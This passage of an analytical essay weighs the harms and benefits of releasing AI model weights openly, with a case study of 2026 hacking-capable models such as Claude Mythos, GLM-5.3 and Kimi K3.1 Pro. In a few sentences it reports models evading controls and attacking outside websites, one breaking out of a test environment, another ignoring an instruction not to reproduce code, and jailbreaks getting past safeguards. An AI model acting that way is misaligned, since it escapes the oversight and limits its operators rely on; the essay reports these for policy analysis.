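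Critics replied that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's large models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If so, developers could publish small models, leave biology out of the training data and keep most of the research benefit. Others answered that researchers do use medium-sized models, and that better tools will make large ones easier to study. Greenblatt accepts that the case for openness would be much weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models.

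If an equivalent model will be out in six months anyway, releasing one now gives both researchers and terrorists six months of extra access. The research done in those months might still matter a great deal if dangerous AI were about to arrive, but a developer can't weigh years of research benefits against six months of harm.

Greenblatt doesn't campaign for such releases because they would cause deaths now, and it is uncertain whether they would reduce a future risk. He thinks a company would be acting aggressively if it made one without the approval of an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly. He also advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against these releases. He expects open release to become harmful overall once models can speed up AI research substantially or copy themselves and survive without human help.

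### GPT-2 and the models that followed

OpenAI faced an early version of this choice in 2019. Its new model, GPT-2, could write coherent paragraphs, and the company wasn't sure whether criminals would find it useful for tasks such as writing phishing emails. OpenAI published a small version first, then larger ones over several months, so that people could study the effects of each before the next came out. When it saw no significant misuse, it published the full model.

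In August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own model, the same size as the full version. OpenAI didn't publish the full version until November, in the last stage of its release. That stage therefore added little opportunity for misuse, whatever the earlier stages had shown. The lack of visible misuse of the smaller versions was also only moderate evidence that the full one was safe, because nobody can monitor how people use a downloaded model, and small versions may be harmless when the full one isn't.

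In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, which was much more capable than GPT-2, only through its API. The company wanted the revenue, but it also argued that developers can't easily predict how people will use a model, and that it could broaden access to an API over time or restrict it if harm appeared. By 2024 OpenAI saw uses for both open releases and closed services. It thought developers should test very expensive models for catastrophic risks before releasing them either way, and that tests for an open release should include what a malicious user could achieve by fine-tuning.

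EleutherAI, a research group that started with volunteers in 2020, built open models in the style of GPT-3. It argued that its releases would add little danger because large companies already had such models or could build them, and that safety researchers without a company's resources needed models they could examine. Greenblatt later made a similar argument to the second. The first doesn't quite establish that the harm was small, because spammers can't use a model just because a company has it. People who wanted to misuse GPT-3 could reach it only through a service that OpenAI monitored. A better reason to expect little harm from EleutherAI's first models was that they were much smaller than GPT-3.

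The history also shows that a lag is easy to misread. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* quotes Stability AI as saying that about 28 months passed before an open model, EleutherAI's GPT-J, approached the performance of GPT-2. But OpenAI had itself published GPT-2 long before then, so misusers who wanted an open model that good had waited only months.

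### Waiting, grading and regulating

In 2024 NTIA advised the US government to monitor open models and prepare to act, rather than restrict them immediately. It proposed using the best closed models as early indicators, since open models would probably match them "within months or years". The organisations it consulted disagreed about the length of this lag. The Center for AI Policy estimated about a year and a half and Unlearn.AI six months to a year, while Meta and EleutherAI thought nobody could predict it reliably.

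The value of this advice depends on how long open models take to match closed ones. A government that sees a dangerous ability in a closed model 18 months before an open one matches it might be able to pass a law in that time. If the lag is 4 to 7 months, as AISI measured for hacking in 2026, the government would need to have the law ready and use the warning from the closed model only to decide when to apply it.

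The writer Scott Alexander would wait even longer. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), he predicts that ever more capable open models won't be sustainable, but he doesn't think a ban is worth fighting for now. He argues that people hate preparing for disasters but react strongly, even excessively, once one happens, so if criminals use open models for damaging hacks, governments will step in long before the internet collapses. He thinks bioterrorism will also give some warning, because most bioterrorist attacks so far have killed nobody, and AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He expects governments to panic and act as soon as an AI-assisted anthrax attack kills two people instead of one. He makes an exception for AI takeover, because a hostile AI would try to hide its intentions until it could win.

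The strongest objection, which Alexander acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is rare and AI progresses quickly, so there may be no small attack before a catastrophic one becomes possible. Suppose there is one attempt every two years on average, and models take a year to go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of no attempt during that year is e^(−0.5), or 61%. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent too. If it tripled the number of attempts, the chance of having no warning would fall to 22%. These rates are invented, but they show that his reply helps without settling the matter. (He also thinks that hacking alone will alarm governments enough.)

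A ban after the first attack would also be too late to withdraw the model used in it, or any better models published before the ban. And because developers have no logs of how others use their open models, investigators might not find out that the attacker had used AI. Waiting for an incident is therefore more reasonable for hacking, where defenders can repair their systems afterwards, than for a virus that spreads between people.

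Graded openness is meant as an alternative to banning a release or waiting. Özcan and colleagues would keep most models open. If a model exceeds a danger threshold but has clear scientific value, the developer would let only vetted researchers download it, much as the UK Biobank does with medical data. Others could run experiments on the model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

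Vetted downloads are riskier than they look because one leak turns them into an open release. If 200 researchers each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. With ten researchers, it is just under 10%. A sandbox avoids this problem but limits what researchers can do. Graded openness also works only if rival developers follow the same grades. Özcan and colleagues point out that Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under special protection in 2025, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that scored higher on general tests. (Those tests didn't measure help with biological weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous.) Seger and colleagues therefore want governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough.

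The US government has so far relied mostly on voluntary measures. In June 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, officials would test the models first and help choose the trusted partners who get them next, but the order creates no licensing requirement. A critic at the Cato Institute, a think tank, warned that the government could use this role against companies it dislikes.

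The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that officials told the companies in August that the testing wouldn't apply to Chinese open models. An article by Tech Policy Press objects that, although banning open models would be a terrible idea, their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. The exemption avoids an obvious practical problem, since a voluntary American programme has little influence over a Chinese developer, but it means that the models nobody can withdraw get the least official scrutiny before release. The government still hadn't published its framework in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, notes that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

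By November the administration was considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It had not restricted the models themselves. The Biden administration's 2025 export rule for AI had covered the weights of some closed models but not published weights. The Commerce Department moved to rescind that rule that month, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

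Congress may go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. The power to block a model would help against an open release only if it were used before the weights were published. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that a House member is also revising a bill to require more reporting of safety incidents. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and it isn't yet clear what they will do about AI.

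The European Union's binding AI Act exempts developers of genuinely open-source models from maintaining technical documentation for regulators and providing information to companies that build on the model. They must still obey copyright law and publish a summary of the training data, according to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*. The exemptions don't apply to models that pose "systemic risk". A model may be classified this way if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Its developer must then assess risks continuously, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, whether or not the weights are public. A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but it will miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power unless regulators use the Act's other criteria.

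### Errors to look for

Developers sometimes treat a rival's announced model as already released, and so put the added harm of releasing their own at zero. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a rival will publish an equivalent model in two months as planned. Over a five-year horizon, the developer's release adds two months of harm if the rival publishes and 60 if it doesn't, so the expected figure is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 60, or 13.6 months. Developers do change such plans; Özcan and colleagues report that OpenAI announced an open model in 2025 and then postponed it, citing safety concerns.

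Analysts can also go wrong by comparing the average results of open release and restricted access without considering that only restricted access is reversible. Suppose a developer thinks there is an 80% chance that an open release would do 10 more units of good than harm each month, and a 20% chance that it would do 30 more units of harm than good. Publishing now has an expected gain of 2 units a month, or 120 over five years. If the developer could first learn which case was true by running a closed service for six months, it would publish only in the good case. The expected gain over the remaining 54 months would be 0.8 × 10 × 54, or 432, even if the service itself brought no benefit. If the developer learned nothing from the trial, waiting would only reduce the expected gain from 120 to 108. The advantage of waiting shrinks if a rival would publish a similar model regardless.

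The easiest error to miss is counting only the harm a release adds while counting its benefits in full. In the table of four situations, a developer could cite the 5 units of added harm alongside the 120 units of benefit that the model would bring if it were the only one. People make the same error when they cite the benefits of all open models to support one release. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told US lawmakers that open models lower costs across industry (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). That is a reason not to ban all open models, but it doesn't show how much the next one would add. Opponents of a release make the reverse mistake if they compare Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths a year with the small extra benefit of a model that already has several equals.

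## Applying the steps to AI hacking capabilities released in 2026

Over eight months of 2026, Anthropic limited a model capable of hacking to selected users, Z.AI published one that did nearly as well on one test, and Moonshot prepared to publish a strong model with reduced hacking skills. An analyst can apply all six steps to the two Chinese releases, although several of the numbers are still guesses.

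### From April to November

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first AI model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish on its own. It didn't offer the model to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Mythos #2* that Anthropic gave access, along with $100 million of free use, to a group of large companies and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Defenders in this programme, Project Glasswing, found more than 10,000 flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), which Anthropic published in September.

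Z.AI released GLM-5.2 openly in mid-June. Later that month the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyber threats faster, larger and more sophisticated. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could reserve these capabilities for well-meaning users.

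On 14 August Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws. Z.AI said the model was so good at this that it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Selected security partners could use the model during that time. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models that match or nearly match the best models at hacking, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Z.AI published the weights at the end of August. CAISI assessed the model on 17 September, and Anthropic's report followed on 29 September.

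In October, software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) mentions PHP2Shell and a flaw in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code.

The same month, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. A week later Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company had removed hacking-related material from the model's training and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Tencent reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in early November, and Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. On 17 November, Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg still described the export controls as a draft. The draft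 could also restrict the overseas deployment of language models that officials consider "world-leading".

### What GLM-5.3 gave attackers

The baseline for judging Z.AI's decision is the world we would expect if it had withheld GLM-5.3's weights. In late August, that world had several open models, including GLM-5.2, while Mythos Preview was still restricted.

Anthropic mainly compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos. On a test of exploiting flaws in part of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference could easily be chance, so on this task at least, GLM-5.3 seems to have reached a level that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. But the comparison doesn't measure how much the release added to attackers' capabilities, because they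 had never had Mythos.

A comparison with GLM-5.2 is more useful for that. On 100 tasks from another Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in four, and GLM-5.2 in none. This suggests a real improvement, but four successes are limited evidence, since a model that fails all 100 tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%.

Hacking by experts roughly follows the maximum rule, so GLM-5.3 added misuse to the extent that it was better than what attackers could already use. The risk of losing control of a model instead grows with the number of organisations running it, because each adds its own chance of an accident. An open release lets more organisations run the model. Over the summer, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that their models had evaded controls and attacked outside websites, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at AISI. Nobody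 has a good estimate of the chance of an accident, so the figures below cover misuse only.

Restricted Mythos was hardly a substitute. Saxe's argument concerned monitored services, which attackers can reach through fake accounts. Only organisations that Anthropic had chosen could use Mythos, so s was close to zero for almost every attacker unless somebody stole the model or leaked access to it.

Attackers could also try the closed models that anyone can buy. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in that result, and its safeguards aren't perfect. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that Amazon alerted the White House in June to a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable.

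GLM-5.2 was the best substitute, but only for some tasks. In June, SecureWorld's *Alert* reported that it was roughly in Mythos's range at detecting flaws, but on CAISI's browser test it did far worse than Mythos at building attacks. Attackers therefore already had a good tool for finding flaws, but not for turning them into working attacks. If GLM-5.2 met 80% of attackers' needs for finding flaws and 30% for building attacks, and both kinds of help mattered equally, s would be 55%, and GLM-5.3 would add 45% of its stand-alone harm. The percentages are guesses, but the tests support the difference between the two tasks.

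The price may also have drawn in new attackers. In one of Anthropic's experiments, a smaller version of the model combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack. This took $20.40, eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a researcher's attention. But the researcher was an expert, and a beginner might not have known what to ask for or whether the result worked. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint said in June that many AI-made attacks found so far weren't very good, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. He thought attackers' skill at using AI on a large scale lagged behind their desire to.

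Longer attacks are harder for GLM-5.3 too. In the tests that The Straits Times describes, it completed three of 13 scenarios, and even that count is generous because the security firm Irregular required only one success in each. The model refused none of the offensive tasks. In other tests, it reproduced code from memory after Irregular had told it not to, so a high score doesn't always mean the model worked out the answer.

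### How much sooner attackers got it

GLM-5.3's weights came out nearly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos, so Anthropic's restriction kept such abilities from most attackers for roughly that long. CAISI similarly estimated that GLM-5.3 was four months behind the best American models, and AISI estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2. Barry estimates a somewhat longer lag for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

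How much earlier the harm came because of Z.AI's release depends instead on the date of the next equivalent release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were due by 4 November, 68 days after GLM-5.3's. If the two models are equally useful to attackers, Z.AI brought the misuse forward by about 68 days. Without its two-week delay, Z.AI would have brought it forward by 82 days, so the delay prevented about 17% of the harm even if no defender used the extra time.

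The wait would probably have been longer than 68 days. K3.1 Pro may be less useful to attackers than GLM-5.3, and Moonshot might have filtered it more heavily if GLM-5.3 hadn't been public. The draft export controls might also have stopped a later release by another company. But the wait could have been shorter, because the Chinese company 360 Technology said in June that it had developed its own version of Mythos, though it might never have released it.

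Suppose there was a 60% chance that someone else would have published an equivalent, after four months on average, and the analyst counts harm over two years. The expected wait is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 24, or 12 months. If GLM-5.2 already met 55% of attackers' needs, GLM-5.3 added 45% of 12 months, or 5.4 months of its stand-alone harm. Most of this comes from the 40% chance that nobody else would have published, which is the estimate with the least evidence.

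### What defenders did, and what Z.AI could have done

The Glasswing partners had five months to look for flaws with Mythos before GLM-5.3's release. Z.AI's customers and partners had much less time with GLM-5.3, but the company says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Z.AI warned affected organisations before it published GLM-5.3's weights, and it offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

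These counts come from the companies themselves and cover flaws found, not fixes installed. If preparation halves the harm rate every six months, as in the earlier example, the time between Mythos and GLM-5.3 prevented a little over 40% of the harm that an open Mythos would have caused, but nobody has measured the real halving time. The number of flaws found suggests that defenders were active, but fixing 10,000 flaws makes little difference if attackers can easily find another 10,000.

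Other developers didn't publicly lower their safeguards in response to GLM-5.3, and several Chinese companies became more careful. Ding and Anderson connect the change to the government's export proposal, which may well explain Tencent's and Alibaba's decisions. It explains Moonshot's less well, because Moonshot removed material from K3.1 Pro's training data, which it must have decided to do before training ended, and announced the model only a week after the draft appeared. Moonshot may have expected the rules or acted for its own reasons. Either way, there isn't enough evidence to conclude that GLM-5.3's release made others more cautious.

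Z.AI gave defenders early access and briefly delayed the release. The main alternative was to keep access restricted for several more months, which would have had drawbacks for defenders. Most of them weren't among Anthropic's partners, and Axios reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the American models' safeguards blocked its requests for help with its investigation. Some organisations also won't send their code to any outside company and need a model they can run themselves.

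However, Z.AI was already giving security partners access in controlled environments. It could have let in more defenders while software makers fixed the flaws the model had found. Two weeks is too short for most of that work. On the estimates above, a longer restricted period would have been better unless a rival was about to publish an equivalent model. Z.AI acknowledged that it wouldn't be able to control how people used or modified the published weights.

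### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the "absolute frontier"

GLM-5.3 belongs in the baseline for Moonshot's decision, because Z.AI can't take its weights back. Moonshot's published comparison is instead between K3.1 Pro and a similar version without the filtering. On the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and the unfiltered version scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express. Nobody has independently verified either score. Even if both are right, the difference between them measures the effect of the filtering, not of the release, because attackers never had the unfiltered version.

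The effect of the filtering depends on how attackers would use the model. The filtered version succeeds about a tenth less often, but it fails twice as often (19.0% instead of 9.5%). The table shows what these failure rates would mean if every attempt were independent.

| What the attacker needs | Unfiltered version | Filtered version |
|---|---|---|
| One success in one attempt | 90.5% | 81.0% |
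| One success in two attempts | 99.1% | 96.4% |
| Ten successes in a row | 37% | 12% |

An attacker who can try again loses very little, but one who gets caught after any failure in a ten-step attack loses about two-thirds of their chance of success. Retrying helps less in practice than in the table, because real attempts aren't independent, and a model that fails at a hard task will often fail again.

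The model also retains its general coding skills, and fine-tuning could restore some of the hacking skills. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect. Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention, but the filtering probably makes K3.1 Pro less useful for this.

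Under the maximum rule, K3.1 Pro adds expert misuse only where it is better than GLM-5.3. Attackers who want privacy have a practical reason to stay with GLM-5.3, because it needs far less memory. It has 320 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up a model's weights), while K3.1 Pro is in the 3-trillion class, roughly nine times as large. Some attackers might still gain from having both.

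If GLM-5.3 meets 95% of attackers' needs and a better open model appears in four months, K3.1 Pro adds 5% of four months, or 0.2 months, of its stand-alone harm. If GLM-5.3 meets only 70%, the figure is 1.2 months. Both are well below the 5.4 months for GLM-5.3, mainly because attackers can already run a strong open model privately. K3.1 Pro would add more harm if its test scores understated its abilities, or if it turned out to be much better at long attacks.

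Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Whether this is a good rule depends on which models set the frontier.

If closed models count toward the frontier, the rule allows far too much. Anthropic extended the frontier when it announced Mythos in April. Under this reading, another company could have published an equally capable model the next day without extending the frontier, and attackers would have gained the capability nearly five months early. GLM-5.3 would also pass, and K3.1 Pro probably would too, given how far open models have trailed closed ones at hacking.

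Defining the frontier by open models alone gives a much better rule, because it tests for nearly the same thing as the maximum rule. It is unclear whether K3.1 Pro meets it. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a public test of finding known flaws, but Moonshot's 81.0% comes from a different test, so the two scores can't be compared. Running both models on the same tests would largely settle the question, and there was time to do this before the weights were due. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered K3.1 Pro's predecessor, which Moonshot had launched on 16 July and whose weights it planned to publish by 27 July.

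Even this version of the rule has gaps. It leaves out price and ease of use, so a model that is no more capable but much cheaper to run would pass. A model could also be behind on average but the best at a task that attackers care about. If every developer followed the rule, the open frontier would stay where it is, but one developer who ignored it would raise the limit for all the others. Z.AI raised it in August, when it published a model well ahead of GLM-5.2.

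Moonshot's choice is reasonable if GLM-5.3 is at least as useful to attackers. If it isn't, Alibaba's decision to withhold its weights is safer, because Alibaba can watch for misuse and withdraw access. However, Qwen's users can't run or adapt the full model themselves.

### Evidence of actual harm

Epoch AI's Firefox study, in which GLM-5.3 worked from fixes that users didn't have yet, shows most clearly what an attacker could do with the model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that the model could produce a web page that let an attacker read files on the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Firefox has about 200 million users. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains that the model worked without help after an initial instruction and succeeded against every Firefox version that was current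 between 17 September and 26 October.

According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), each attack took the model between 12 and 48 hours and relied on a flaw that nobody had yet made public. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed that flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. A similar attempt on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of spending, though a better model might succeed. The danger therefore varies a great deal between products. Epoch AI advises software makers to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them and to avoid fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

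An attacker with the capability shown in the study would still have to bring victims to the page and profit from the theft. To estimate how much misuse the release added, researchers would also need to run the same test on GLM-5.2 and on a team of human experts. If GLM-5.2 could do it for $5,000, the release made an already possible attack cheaper.

There is also evidence of real attacks with open models. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. The number of countries doesn't show how much damage they did or whether they could have done it without AI. But they used DeepSeek's model at a time when CAISI rated Z.AI's GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking. This is some evidence that older or weaker models are good enough for part of what attackers want, which would reduce the harm that GLM-5.3 added.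 In August, before GLM-5.3's weights were public, researchers at the company Dream reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

The October flaws are the hardest evidence to interpret. Lambert describes a steep rise in disclosures, an increase in reported hacks and, according to the Wall Street Journal, strain among the people who respond to them. He doesn't name any model as the source of the flaws. Disclosures of serious flaws would probably rise if attackers were using GLM-5.3, but they would also rise if defenders were using Mythos, GLM-5.3 or other models to search software that nobody had checked carefully before. The increase in disclosures alone therefore doesn't show whether open release helped attackers or defenders more.

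The hacks are more relevant than the disclosures, but they are just as hard to attribute to AI. At the end of October, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. Lambert points out that the industry has suffered large thefts for years, so another one is little evidence of AI's role.

### Would an open Mythos have been tolerable in April?

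Lambert had objected to alarm about open models since April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. Even then, he found Mythos a harder case than earlier models because the risk to computer systems was real, not just hypothetical.

In early October he went further, arguing that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had reached the same threshold as Mythos, he said, and more than a month after Z.AI published its weights there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected security incidents to increase faster than they already were, but not to jump suddenly.

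Lambert's argument is weakest where it draws conclusions about April from what happened in August. By late August, the Glasswing partners had spent nearly five months finding flaws with Mythos, and other organisations had had as long to act on the warnings. The restriction that Lambert considers less necessary may therefore be part of the reason there was no visible disaster after GLM-5.3's release. Lambert also assumes that Mythos and GLM-5.3 are equally dangerous. They performed about equally on Anthropic's browser test, but that doesn't establish that they are equally good at long attacks on whole networks.

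Even without that preparation, an open release of Mythos in April would not necessarily have been a disaster. Assuming the same six-month halving time, its harm rate would have started at about 1.7 times that of an equally capable model released in late August, which is still fairly low if the August rate was low. For April to have been ten times worse, the preparation in between would have had to remove nine-tenths of the danger, and nobody has shown that it did. Lambert's conclusion could therefore still hold, but only if GLM-5.3 has caused little harm so far.

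On 30 October he wrote that he largely stood by his claim but was now nervous about it, and that he wasn't an expert on cybersecurity. He thought he should have explained what he meant by "fine", since the software industry would have to make expensive and difficult changes to how it works. He also gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a new period of instability instead of a catastrophe. He still expects people to muddle through by patching the most urgent problems.

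The people he was arguing against had made claims of different strengths. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Mowshowitz predicted "chaos", because attackers would have a huge supply of unknown flaws in almost all software, and thought every alternative to restricting the model was vastly worse. In its announcement, Anthropic said only that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe". If security teams were overstretched for a time but public services kept running, that would count against Wiblin's claim, fit Anthropic's and partly fit Mowshowitz's.

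In September Fasano and colleagues argued that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards "significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors", while accepting that defenders can benefit too. Anthropic wants governments to independently test sufficiently capable models, including GLM-5.3's successors, and wants developers to put safeguards around them. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and would gain commercially from stricter rules for open models. But its findings on capability broadly match CAISI's, and Lambert doesn't dispute them. He and Anthropic disagree about how much harm follows from the capability, and more tests of the model won't settle that.

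### How much a quiet month proves

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Z.AI had withheld GLM-5.3's weights or if Anthropic had released Mythos's. Events since August can still make one view more likely than another, as long as proponents of each view state in advance what they expect.

Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October. Suppose someone initially gave even odds to a "disaster" view, on which there was a 50% chance of a serious GLM-5.3 attack by then, and a "mild" view, on which the chance was 10%. Assuming any such attack would have become public, hearing of none should lower their confidence in the disaster view from 50% to 36%, a noticeable drop but far from a refutation.

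The public might not have learned of such an attack, because Z.AI can't see what people do with the weights on their own machines. If investigators publicly trace only one in five such attacks to a model, the same lack of reports lowers confidence in the disaster view only from 50% to 48%. Lambert's early October argument was therefore weak evidence even before the events later that month. Those events don't give his critics much support either, since both views predicted many more disclosures.

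Some narrower questions can be answered. Anthropic was right in April that other developers would soon have similar capabilities, since an open model matched Mythos on at least one test within five months. The restriction gave defenders time, during which they found thousands of flaws. The worst predictions about an open model of that kind didn't come true in the two months after GLM-5.3's release. On 30 October Lambert wrote that the chaos was still confined to people who run large digital products, though he thought this might change.

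Nobody knows how many break-ins GLM-5.3 added, but better records could narrow the range. Investigators could record which model an attacker used, and for which part of the attack, when they can tell. Researchers could also compare programs that the Glasswing partners checked before August with similar programs that nobody checked. If attackers broke into both kinds equally often from September onwards, the five months of preparation probably achieved little, and releasing Mythos openly in April would have done about as much harm as GLM-5.3 has. If they broke into the unchecked programs far more often, the restriction prevented a good deal of harm, and Lambert's original claim would be much harder to defend.
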